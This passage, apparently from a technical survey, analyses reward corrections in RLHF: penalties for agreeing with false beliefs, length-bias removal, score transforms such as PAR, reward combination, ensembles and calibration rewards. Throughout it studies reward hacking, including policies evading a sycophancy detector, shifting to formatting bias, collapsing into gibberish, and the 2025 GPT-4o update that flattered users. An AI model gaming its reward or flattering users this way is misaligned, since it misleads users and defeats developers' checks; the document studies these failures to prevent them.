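A penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief can be too weak or too strong, like a length penalty. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest one that stops training from making agreement more common. Recall that $p$ is the starting model's rate of agreement on a prompt, and that $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing response multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The optimal policy then agrees at the rate

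$$\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\,m_1}{p\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals $p$ exactly when $e^{-\lambda/\beta}\,m_1 = m_0$. If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, agreement does not rise and no penalty is necessary. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

$$\lambda^* = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one produced by the penalty is closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds among agreeing responses or among correcting ones, so it preserves the reward model's other preferences within each group.

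In the earlier example, capping all scores at 2 raised agreement from 50% to 67% at a $\beta$ of 1. With the cap, $m_1$ is 2.72 and $m_0$ is 1.32, so a penalty of 0.72 brings the rate back to 50%. Without the cap, agreement falls even with no penalty, so $\lambda^*$ is zero. The penalty doesn't push agreement below the starting model's rate in either case.

The formula requires a separate estimate for each prompt, which takes too much computation at scale. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose one penalty for all prompts with a false premise, chosen so that agreement does not rise on average. This guarantee is weaker, because falling agreement on most prompts could offset a rise on the rest, and meeting it might require no penalty at all.

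The penalty must also apply only when the user is wrong, because it can otherwise discourage agreement with users who are right. When Fein and colleagues removed an agreement-related direction from the internal activity of Skywork-Llama-8B, the model followed users' wrong suggestions less often on a set of reasoning tasks (17.7% instead of 30.5%). But it also followed correct suggestions less often on questions it had got wrong (16.0% instead of 35.9%).

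#### Errors in the detector

Detector errors enter the same calculation. What follows is a derivation from the formula, not a result of Shapira and colleagues. Suppose the detector flags a share $h$ of agreeing responses and, by mistake, a share $f$ of correcting ones, regardless of their scores. Agreement stays at its starting rate if

$$m_1\,\big(1 - h + h\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\big) = m_0\,\big(1 - f + f\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\big)$$

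With $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the penalty in the example has to rise from 0.72 to 0.93. Training also raises the share of agreeing responses that the detector misses from 10% to 22%.

Even an unlimited penalty removes only the responses the detector flags. If $m_1/m_0$ is larger than $(1-f)/(1-h)$, which is 9 here, no penalty can stop agreement from rising. Strong optimisation easily exceeds this limit. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, $m_1/m_0$ is 55 if every agreeing response scores 0.2 more than every correcting one.

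A real policy may do worse, because it can learn which phrasings the detector misses. The detector is also likely to wrongly flag tactful corrections that begin by acknowledging the user's view, and penalizing these would teach the policy to be blunt.

This practice predates the derivation. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model. Penalising these markers reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models. Shapira and colleagues report that this test used best-of-$N$ selection. They have not tested their own penalty in training, so how well it works in PPO is unknown.

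### When longer answers are better

The main objection to subtracting the effect of length is that longer answers may deserve higher scores. Suppose 1,000 extra characters add 0.3 points of real quality on average and 0.5 points of bias. Regression estimates a trend of 0.8 points, and subtracting all of it undervalues the longer answer by 0.3. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.625 would subtract only the 0.5 points of bias, but the developer cannot know this value without a separate measure of quality. Training a reward model to ignore length, as in *ODIN* (2024), also relies on the assumption that the whole effect of length is bias.

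Huang and colleagues accept that independence can fail for particular kinds of prompt and offer $\gamma$ to adjust for this. In their DPO runs they tried values from 0 to 1, and full subtraction gave the highest win rate in all four pairings. This is some evidence that subtraction lost little quality on general instructions. But the win rate is also adjusted for length, so it may undercount any quality that came from longer answers.

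Results from Singhal and colleagues suggest that the value of length depends on the task. They selected the longest of eight responses from the starting model and had the simulated judges compare it with an ordinary response. The longest response won 57% of comparisons on Stack, but only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Stack's technical questions may need fuller answers, although the judges' bias toward longer responses could also contribute.

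Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, almost the same as PPO with a real reward model (58%, 58% and 63%). On WebGPT, these responses averaged 118 tokens and the longest-of-eight responses averaged 141, yet the judges liked the shorter ones better. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. A correction that discourages length could also discourage that useful detail.

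Over-correction is easiest to detect where answers can be checked. In Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56% when it was long. A length penalty would widen this gap, even though the model's scores rise with length on RewardBench 2 (a correlation of 0.369). During training, responses shorter than the starting model's and falling accuracy on multi-step questions are warning signs of over-correction.

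### Estimates that go stale

A trend estimated before training describes the starting model's responses, but PPO changes those responses. In Singhal and colleagues' runs on WebGPT, ordinary PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, and response lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. A regression fitted to the starting model's responses would have had almost no data at the lengths the trained policy used, which violates the density assumption. Its estimates at those lengths would depend on a few unusual responses or on extrapolation.

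A successful correction should slow this drift by removing the incentive to write more, but the policy's responses can still become longer or shorter for good reasons. If corrected scores did not correlate with length at the start of training but do in recent batches, that is a sign that the estimate is stale. Checking this requires only the lengths and scores that training already produces.

Refitting the trend during training takes little compute. Huang and colleagues found that a few hundred scored responses were enough for the regression, fewer than many PPO batches contain. However, they did not test refitting. One risk is that if the policy learns to give fuller answers where they help, a new fit will subtract the resulting link between length and quality as if it were bias.

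Fixed length limits also become outdated, and they ignore differences between prompts. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Limiting responses to about 4,000 tokens hardly affected its score on the easier MATH500 problems (86.5, compared with 87.2 for ordinary GRPO), but its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 41.0 to 32.5.

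Measuring length relative to the other responses in the group keeps the reference up to date, but the size of the penalty depends on the unit. An earlier method divides by the standard deviation of the lengths, which shrinks as the policy becomes consistent on easy problems. If it falls from 100 tokens to 5, a response 10 tokens longer than average goes from 0.1 standard deviations above the average to 2, and the penalty rises sharply. Under this method, the MATH500 score fell to 76.0 or 60.5, depending on the strength of the penalty, because the model left out necessary steps. Li and colleagues divide by the average length instead, which does not shrink in this way, and their model scored 88.7.

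### Policies that move to another attribute

Removing one bias makes the others relatively more rewarding. Suppose a starting model gives three responses with equal probability and $\beta$ is 1. The plain response correctly scores 1. The padded one scores 2 but should score 0.5, and the heavily formatted one scores 1.6 but should score 0.4. The table shows the optimal policy before and after an exact correction for length.

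| Response | Score | Probability | Score after length correction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Padded | 2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Heavily formatted | 1.6 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.53 |

The correction works as intended on padding, and the best response becomes more likely. But more than half of the responses are now heavily formatted. Average quality rises only from 0.56 to 0.59, whereas correcting for both attributes would raise it to 0.71.

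Reducing one bias can also directly increase another when the two are linked. Lamparth and colleagues found that shorter replies in their Reddit data endorsed the poster more often, and that their length penalty made policies overconfident. Fein and colleagues expect such shifts in general, because the attributes that reward models wrongly reward tend to occur together and alongside real quality.

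Substitution is hard to detect with the usual measurements, because the length stays level and the corrected score rises, just as they would if the policy were improving. Developers can detect it only by also tracking attributes that the correction does not target, and some of these are hard to measure. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more likely a response was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy could therefore gain reward by imitating another model's phrasing, and counting characters, bullet points or agreeing replies would not reveal it.

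## Centring, bounding, rescaling and combining scores

A penalty on length or agreement requires measuring that attribute in every response. Other corrections centre, bound or rescale the scores, using only the scores themselves. They are mainly meant to stop extreme scores from destabilising the value model and the policy updates. Because they don't measure any attribute, they cannot target a specific bias, though they can slow down a policy that exploits one. Developers who train on several rewards at once face a related problem, since rewards on different scales cannot sensibly be added together.

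### Six ways to transform a score

Suppose three responses to a prompt score 1, 3 and 8. Scores during training so far have a mean $\mu$ of 2, a standard deviation $s$ of 2, and a range from −4 to 8. The starting model's responses to this prompt serve as references. Their average score is 2, and 85% score below 3. The last three columns show the reward for each response.

| Operation | Formula | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 8 |
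|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | $(r-\mu)/s$ | −0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Clipping | $\mathrm{clip}(r,\ \mu-s,\ \mu+s)$ | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Min-max rescaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Reference subtraction | $r-\bar r_{\text{ref}}$ | −1.00 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)}\big)$ | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| Preference as reward (PAR) | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

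In the raw scores, the gap between 3 and 8 is 2.5 times the gap between 1 and 3. Standardising, min-max rescaling and reference subtraction keep that ratio. Clipping, the log-sigmoid and PAR reduce the upper gap to roughly half the lower one, so the policy gains less from pushing an already high score higher.

Standardising is meant to keep rewards the same size whatever units the reward model uses, but the running standard deviation can drift. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided PPO rewards by the running standard deviation, which rose throughout training. The rewards shrank and the policy learned more slowly, so they dropped the division.

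Clipping reduces the influence of outliers, but its limits move with the average. If the policy's mean score increases to 6 while the standard deviation stays at 2, the ceiling rises from 4 to 8. The response that scored 8 would then keep its full score.

Min-max rescaling always gives a reward between 0 and 1, but a single outlier can permanently change the scale. In the example, one score of 20 would double the range from 12 to 24 and halve every later gap between rewards.

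### Subtracting the score of a reference response

Shen and colleagues call their reward contrastive. Before training, they sample up to five responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them. During PPO, they subtract the average of these scores from the score of each new response. This makes rewards for easy and hard prompts more comparable and the updates less noisy.

They also argue that the subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. Their proof concerns the average reward on a prompt. The subtraction is a prompt shift, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

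Llama-7B policies trained with the contrastive reward still did better than ordinary PPO. GPT-4 compared the responses in both orders, and human annotators settled ties and inconsistent verdicts. The contrastive policy's wins exceeded its losses by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness prompts and 6.1 points on a separate safety dataset. On helpfulness prompts, the lead was 18.5 points with five reference responses, 14.7 with three and 2.9 with one. These comparisons are small, and with 100 harmlessness prompts, the standard error of the 17.7-point lead is nearly 7 points.

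Other measurements are less consistent. On a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, one outside reward model scored the contrastive policy's response above PPO's in 54.4% of cases and another in 77.2%. A Mistral-7B policy scored 6.90 on MT-Bench with the contrastive reward and 6.88 with ordinary PPO.

Part of the gain may come from a second change. Shen and colleagues found that subtraction made the rewards smaller, which acted like a lower learning rate. They therefore multiplied the centred score by

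$$\lambda = \frac{\text{running mean of the raw scores}}{\text{running mean of the centred scores}}$$

If these means are 3 and 0.5, $\lambda$ is 6, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient by 6. $\lambda$ also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scores. Adding 3 to every raw score would double $\lambda$ to 12 without changing the reward model's preferences. Early in training, the denominator is close to zero because the policy still resembles the starting model. The published comparison doesn't separate the effect of centring from that of stronger optimisation.

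### Saturating rewards: the log-sigmoid and PAR

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. It calls a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. The aim is a policy that produces each response in proportion to its starting probability times its probability of being good, with the second probability raised to a power that sets how strongly training favours good responses. The optimal policy has this form if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good, which is the log-sigmoid of the centred score.

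Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Both are clearly good, but their raw scores differ by 2.3 points. At a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01.

The reference sets the point at which rewards begin to level off, so it should be a good response that the policy can realistically match. For helpfulness, the researchers used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that".

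In PPO runs with a small PaLM 2 model, applying a log-sigmoid to centred scores gave higher win rates than raw scores at every distance from the starting model. Policies trained on raw scores often formatted helpful answers as lists and answered harmlessness prompts by telling the user to consult a professional. The transform made both habits less common, presumably by weakening the incentive to raise scores that were already high, since it contains no term for either habit. Centring alone made no difference, and a log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw scores.

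PAR, which Fu and colleagues introduced, uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm. With $M$ reference responses, the reward is

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

Fu and colleagues want a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. The policy starts as the reference model, so its centred scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. When the sigmoid's steepest point was 3 points higher, the policy learned more slowly at the start, and training still led to reward hacking later.

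Raising a score from 8 points below the reference to 5 points below adds almost 3 to the log-sigmoid reward but only 0.006 to the PAR reward. The log-sigmoid therefore still gives the policy a strong incentive to improve its worst responses, but its rewards have no lower limit. PAR avoids very negative rewards but provides little training signal for responses far below the reference.

To show that PAR stabilises the value model, Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At their setting of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain the stability, because it allows every token to have a reward close to 1, whereas only the last token receives the score. A simpler and stronger argument is that a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the score's own contribution to the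 return varies little.

### The comparison on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. After one pass through the prompts, they measured the model's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
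| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Policies with win rates near zero had stopped giving usable answers. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on raw scores wrote a meaningless string of technical and cosmic-sounding words. In a separate run on other data, a policy described Caribbean holidays at length when the user wanted a price comparison with Las Vegas.

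Much of this collapse comes from the low KL coefficient, which was 0.005 in all these runs, a tenth of the common value of 0.05. At 0.005, the optimal policy is practically certain to favour a response over another that scores 3 points lower. With PAR, raising a score from 5 to 8 points above the reference multiplies the odds by only 3.6. Fu and colleagues' test showed that a stronger KL penalty reduces the problem without any transform.

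The same effect may explain why min-max rescaling succeeds. Dividing scores by a range of 12 changes the optimal policy as much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.06. Dividing them by a standard deviation of 2 is equivalent to raising it only to 0.01. The range of a set of scores is always at least twice its standard deviation, so min-max rescaling restrains the policy more than standardising does. A fair comparison would tune the KL coefficient separately for each reward.

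Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the score at a fixed value instead, and lower caps reduced reward hacking.

With bounding, the reward stopped growing before the responses became useless, but the preference for length remained. The model trained with PAR gave responses 34% longer than the starting model's, even though the training code also deducted points from responses above a maximum length.

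Further tests support centring and saturation. PAR with one reference response did about as well as with ten, but a sigmoid without centring did much worse. The reward model's probability of preferring a response to the reference matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that the match weakened, so higher scores gave little reliable information about quality. In a second pass through the prompts, PAR's win rate stayed high while the win rate of min-max rescaling declined.

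### Other models, other algorithms and a human check

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on four models and three algorithms, using helpfulness prompts and GPT-5-nano as judge. One algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is similar to PPO but simpler, with a value model but no limit on update size. The table shows the win rate against each starting model.

| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
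|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw: declined; PAR: kept improving | Raw: fell to 40%; PAR: about 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw: fell to 0%; PAR: stable | Raw: fell to 0%; PAR: improved slightly | Both declined slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw: collapsed; PAR: stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw: fell to 52%; PAR: about 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved | Both stable | Raw: about 84%; PAR: about 81% |

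PAR helped most where training on raw scores collapsed, which happened only with the two algorithms that use a value model. GRPO also undoes part of PAR's saturation by standardising rewards within each group. Scores 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference give PAR rewards of 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but standardising these three as a group gives −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00.

DPO was a strong alternative. On Llama3.1-8B it reached about 74%, well above both GRPO runs.

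To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from the PAR run on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's response in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. They agreed with each other on 78% of pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. This reasonably supports the judge, but the researchers knew the project and saw no responses from the competing methods, so the check doesn't confirm the ranking of transforms.

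Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on peak performance, the win rate of the best checkpoint in a run. Its main advantage is that good performance lasts longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The reward curve also levels off during this period, which gives developers a signal to stop. A developer who can test every checkpoint with a reliable judge has less to gain from PAR.

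### Adding up different rewards

Developers often combine a reward for helpfulness with others for accuracy, safety or format. The usual method is a weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. The weights reflect the developer's priorities only if the rewards vary by similar amounts.

Suppose a reward model scores helpfulness on an open-ended scale and a classifier scores accuracy from 0 to 1. The developer gives both scores a weight of 1.

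| Response | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Sum | Sum after standardising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.2 | 12.2 | −0.18 |
| B | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | −0.69 |

Across the three responses, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 3.27 and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.31, so accuracy has almost no influence on the sum. Response A scores highest although it is mostly inaccurate. Even with a weight of 5 on accuracy, A would still score higher than B, 13.0 to 12.5. The two rewards have equal influence only when the weight is about 10.6. Standardising each reward before adding them also gives them equal influence, and B then scores highest.

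Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, build this into GRPO. For each reward $k$ they calculate a separate advantage within the group of responses to a prompt, then add the results:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

A final standardisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

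Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first and then standardises the total, which can hide the size of an improvement. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and 0.71. Liu and colleagues' method gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, because the better response scores higher on both rewards.

The other problem, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes, arises when rewards conflict. If one response earns 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and another earns 0 and 0.99, their totals differ by only 0.01, but GRPO still rescales that difference into a full-sized advantage.

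Standardising rewards separately exaggerates small differences within each one, so in a group of two, accuracy scores of 0.50 and 0.51 end up as far apart as scores of 0 and 1. It can also conflict with weights that the developer chose deliberately. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding the rewards before standardising discards information about how each total divides between them. But if the weights reflect exactly how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, responses with equal totals are equally good and the policy doesn't need that information.

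Standardising each reward separately usually helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8% with separate standardisation, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and 80.7% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%.

They also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both methods, the model quickly learned to write short answers, the easier of the two goals. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better on AIME competition problems.

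| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate standardisation, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate standardisation, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The same condition would suit a length correction because it would not reward short wrong answers. But it requires a reliable test of correctness, which most chat prompts lack. These results come from GRPO with rewards that a program can check, and PPO with learned reward models may behave differently.

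Another way to combine scores is to sum their log-sigmoids. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good in one respect. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect, provided that the judgements are independent for a given response.

Suppose response A has a 90% chance of being good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while response B has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Each response's raw scores, measured from the references, add up to 4.39, so a plain sum gives the responses equal totals. Multiplying the chances gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so summing the log-sigmoids of the scores gives A 1.8 times the weight of B at a KL coefficient of 1.

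*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* compared this sum with the best of several weighted sums. With this sum, more of the policy's responses beat the starting model's typical response on both qualities, in PPO and in best-of-$N$ selection. The improvement appeared even when the policy had changed little from the starting model and there was little reward hacking to prevent, so balancing the two qualities seems to have helped by itself. However, the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and may have learned some of the same biases. If the reward models for both qualities favour padding, adding their rewards counts that bias twice.

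### Combining several reward models of the same quality

Developers can also train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores. The hope is that the models make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean, the minimum and a mean with a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{pen}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2$$

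Here $K$ is the number of reward models, $\bar R$ is their mean score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The example uses three models and a $\lambda$ of 0.5.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits one model's error | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Exploits a bias all three share | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

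The minimum and the penalised mean both reject the response that only one model scores too highly, but none of the three rules rejects the response that exploits a bias the models share.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on labels from a much larger one, which stood in for human judgement, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In PPO, using either the minimum or the penalised mean of the five models' scores, with a KL coefficient of 0.01, kept the larger model's score from declining. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also limited how much that score improved.

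The results are less encouraging with human preferences. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of five reward models did better than single ones, especially if each model was pretrained separately. When they used the largest reward models to select summaries, the win rate over the starting model was 85.3% with one model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately.

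The five reward models in one ensemble shared several biases. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after PPO on the mean of the five models' rewards, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length after training with another ensemble. Combining reward models therefore offers little protection against length and formatting biases, the ones that matter most here, because they mislead many reward models in the same direction.

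Prompt offsets can also make the minimum and the median meaningless. If one of three reward models adds 10 points to every response on a prompt, that model no longer affects the minimum. The mean rises equally for every response, so the ranking doesn't change. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the reward-model loss that pulls the scores in each pair towards zero. Subtracting each model's reference score should have a similar effect without retraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

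Several large reward models take up a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead trains several output layers on one shared network and takes the minimum of their scores. This uses less memory, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models with a common origin will make similar errors.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Its last layer turns a list of numbers $e$, which represents the prompt and response, into a score. They calculate

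$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

where $M$ summarises the same numbers for all responses in the preference data and $b$ is a constant. $U$ is large when a response differs from those data. In two dimensions, suppose $M$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $b$ at 1, a response one unit along the well-covered first direction has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one along the second has 0.5.

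Subtracting a penalty based on $U$ from each score gave better summaries than ordinary PPO, winning 50% of comparisons and losing 30%. Against a penalty based on disagreement between three smaller reward models, it won 64% and lost 26%. On dialogues, its wins exceeded its losses by only 6.5 and 8.5 points. The method identifies unfamiliar responses, so it can catch those padded far beyond the lengths in the preference data. A bias that the reward model learned from common examples would produce a high score with low uncertainty, so the penalty would be small.

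### The GPT-4o update

Adding a reward can upset a balance that earlier rewards had maintained, as a 2025 update to GPT-4o shows. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April, made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreement, so the new reward probably strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.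 OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A weighted sum can produce this result even if both rewards are useful on most prompts. Suppose the primary reward gives 1.0 to a response that corrects the user and 0.5 to one that agrees, and the user-feedback reward gives them 0.2 and 1.0. With a weight of 0.5 on feedback, the correction scores 1.1 and the agreement 1.0. With a weight of 1, the correction scores 1.2 and the agreement 1.5. The agreement ranks higher at any weight above 0.625, even though the primary reward's scores have not changed.

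OpenAI did not publish the weights or scales of its rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether the feedback reward had too much weight, varied more than the others or mattered less than the other changes. Its usual tests did not reveal the sycophancy. None of its release checks tested for it, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied more on the positive user results. Those results came partly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings of this kind.

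## Rewarding stated confidence when the right answer is known

PPO-C relies on a reward model's score to estimate the quality of a response. On questions with a known answer, such as trivia or mathematics problems, developers can skip the reward model and check the answer directly. The reward then depends only on whether the answer is right and on the policy's stated confidence. This allows the use of a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest reward on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right.

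### Why a quadratic reward works

Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The first term pays for a right answer. The second subtracts the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the result. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

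$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The subtracted square is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise, so a policy does best by stating the true probability. A policy that does so earns $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The last column uses a linear reward, $z - |c - z|$, for comparison.

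| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average | Average, linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Raising confidence from 0.9 to 1 increases the quadratic reward by 0.01 if the answer is right, but lowers it by 0.19 if the answer is wrong. With the linear reward, the gain and the loss are both 0.1, so full confidence gives the highest expected reward even when the chance of being right is 70%. PPO-C has the same linear incentive. The quadratic reward also meets the condition from Tan and colleagues that PPO-C fails, because both sides of their equation equal −2 at every confidence level.

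Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula differently. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is at least $t$. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Declining to answer earns $2t-1$, the average reward for an answer with exactly a $t$ chance of being right. If the policy answers whenever its stated confidence $c$ is at least $t$, averaging over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, as in the quadratic reward. Users who are more or less cautious can therefore apply their own thresholds to the same stated confidence. Wu and colleagues had first tried putting $t$ in the prompt and penalising errors accordingly, but the trained policy declined about equally often whatever the threshold.

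### Protecting accuracy

Rewarding calibration alone can destroy accuracy. Without the first term of the quadratic reward, an honest policy receives $-p(1-p)$ on average, which reaches its maximum of zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained an accurate model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

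Adding a reward for correctness does not make every proper scoring rule safe. The logarithmic score pays $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. It too is highest on average at the true probability, but it has no lower limit. With a correctness reward of 1 and natural logarithms, an honest policy earns

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

An answer with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward unless the policy has an answer with at least about a 65% chance of being right.

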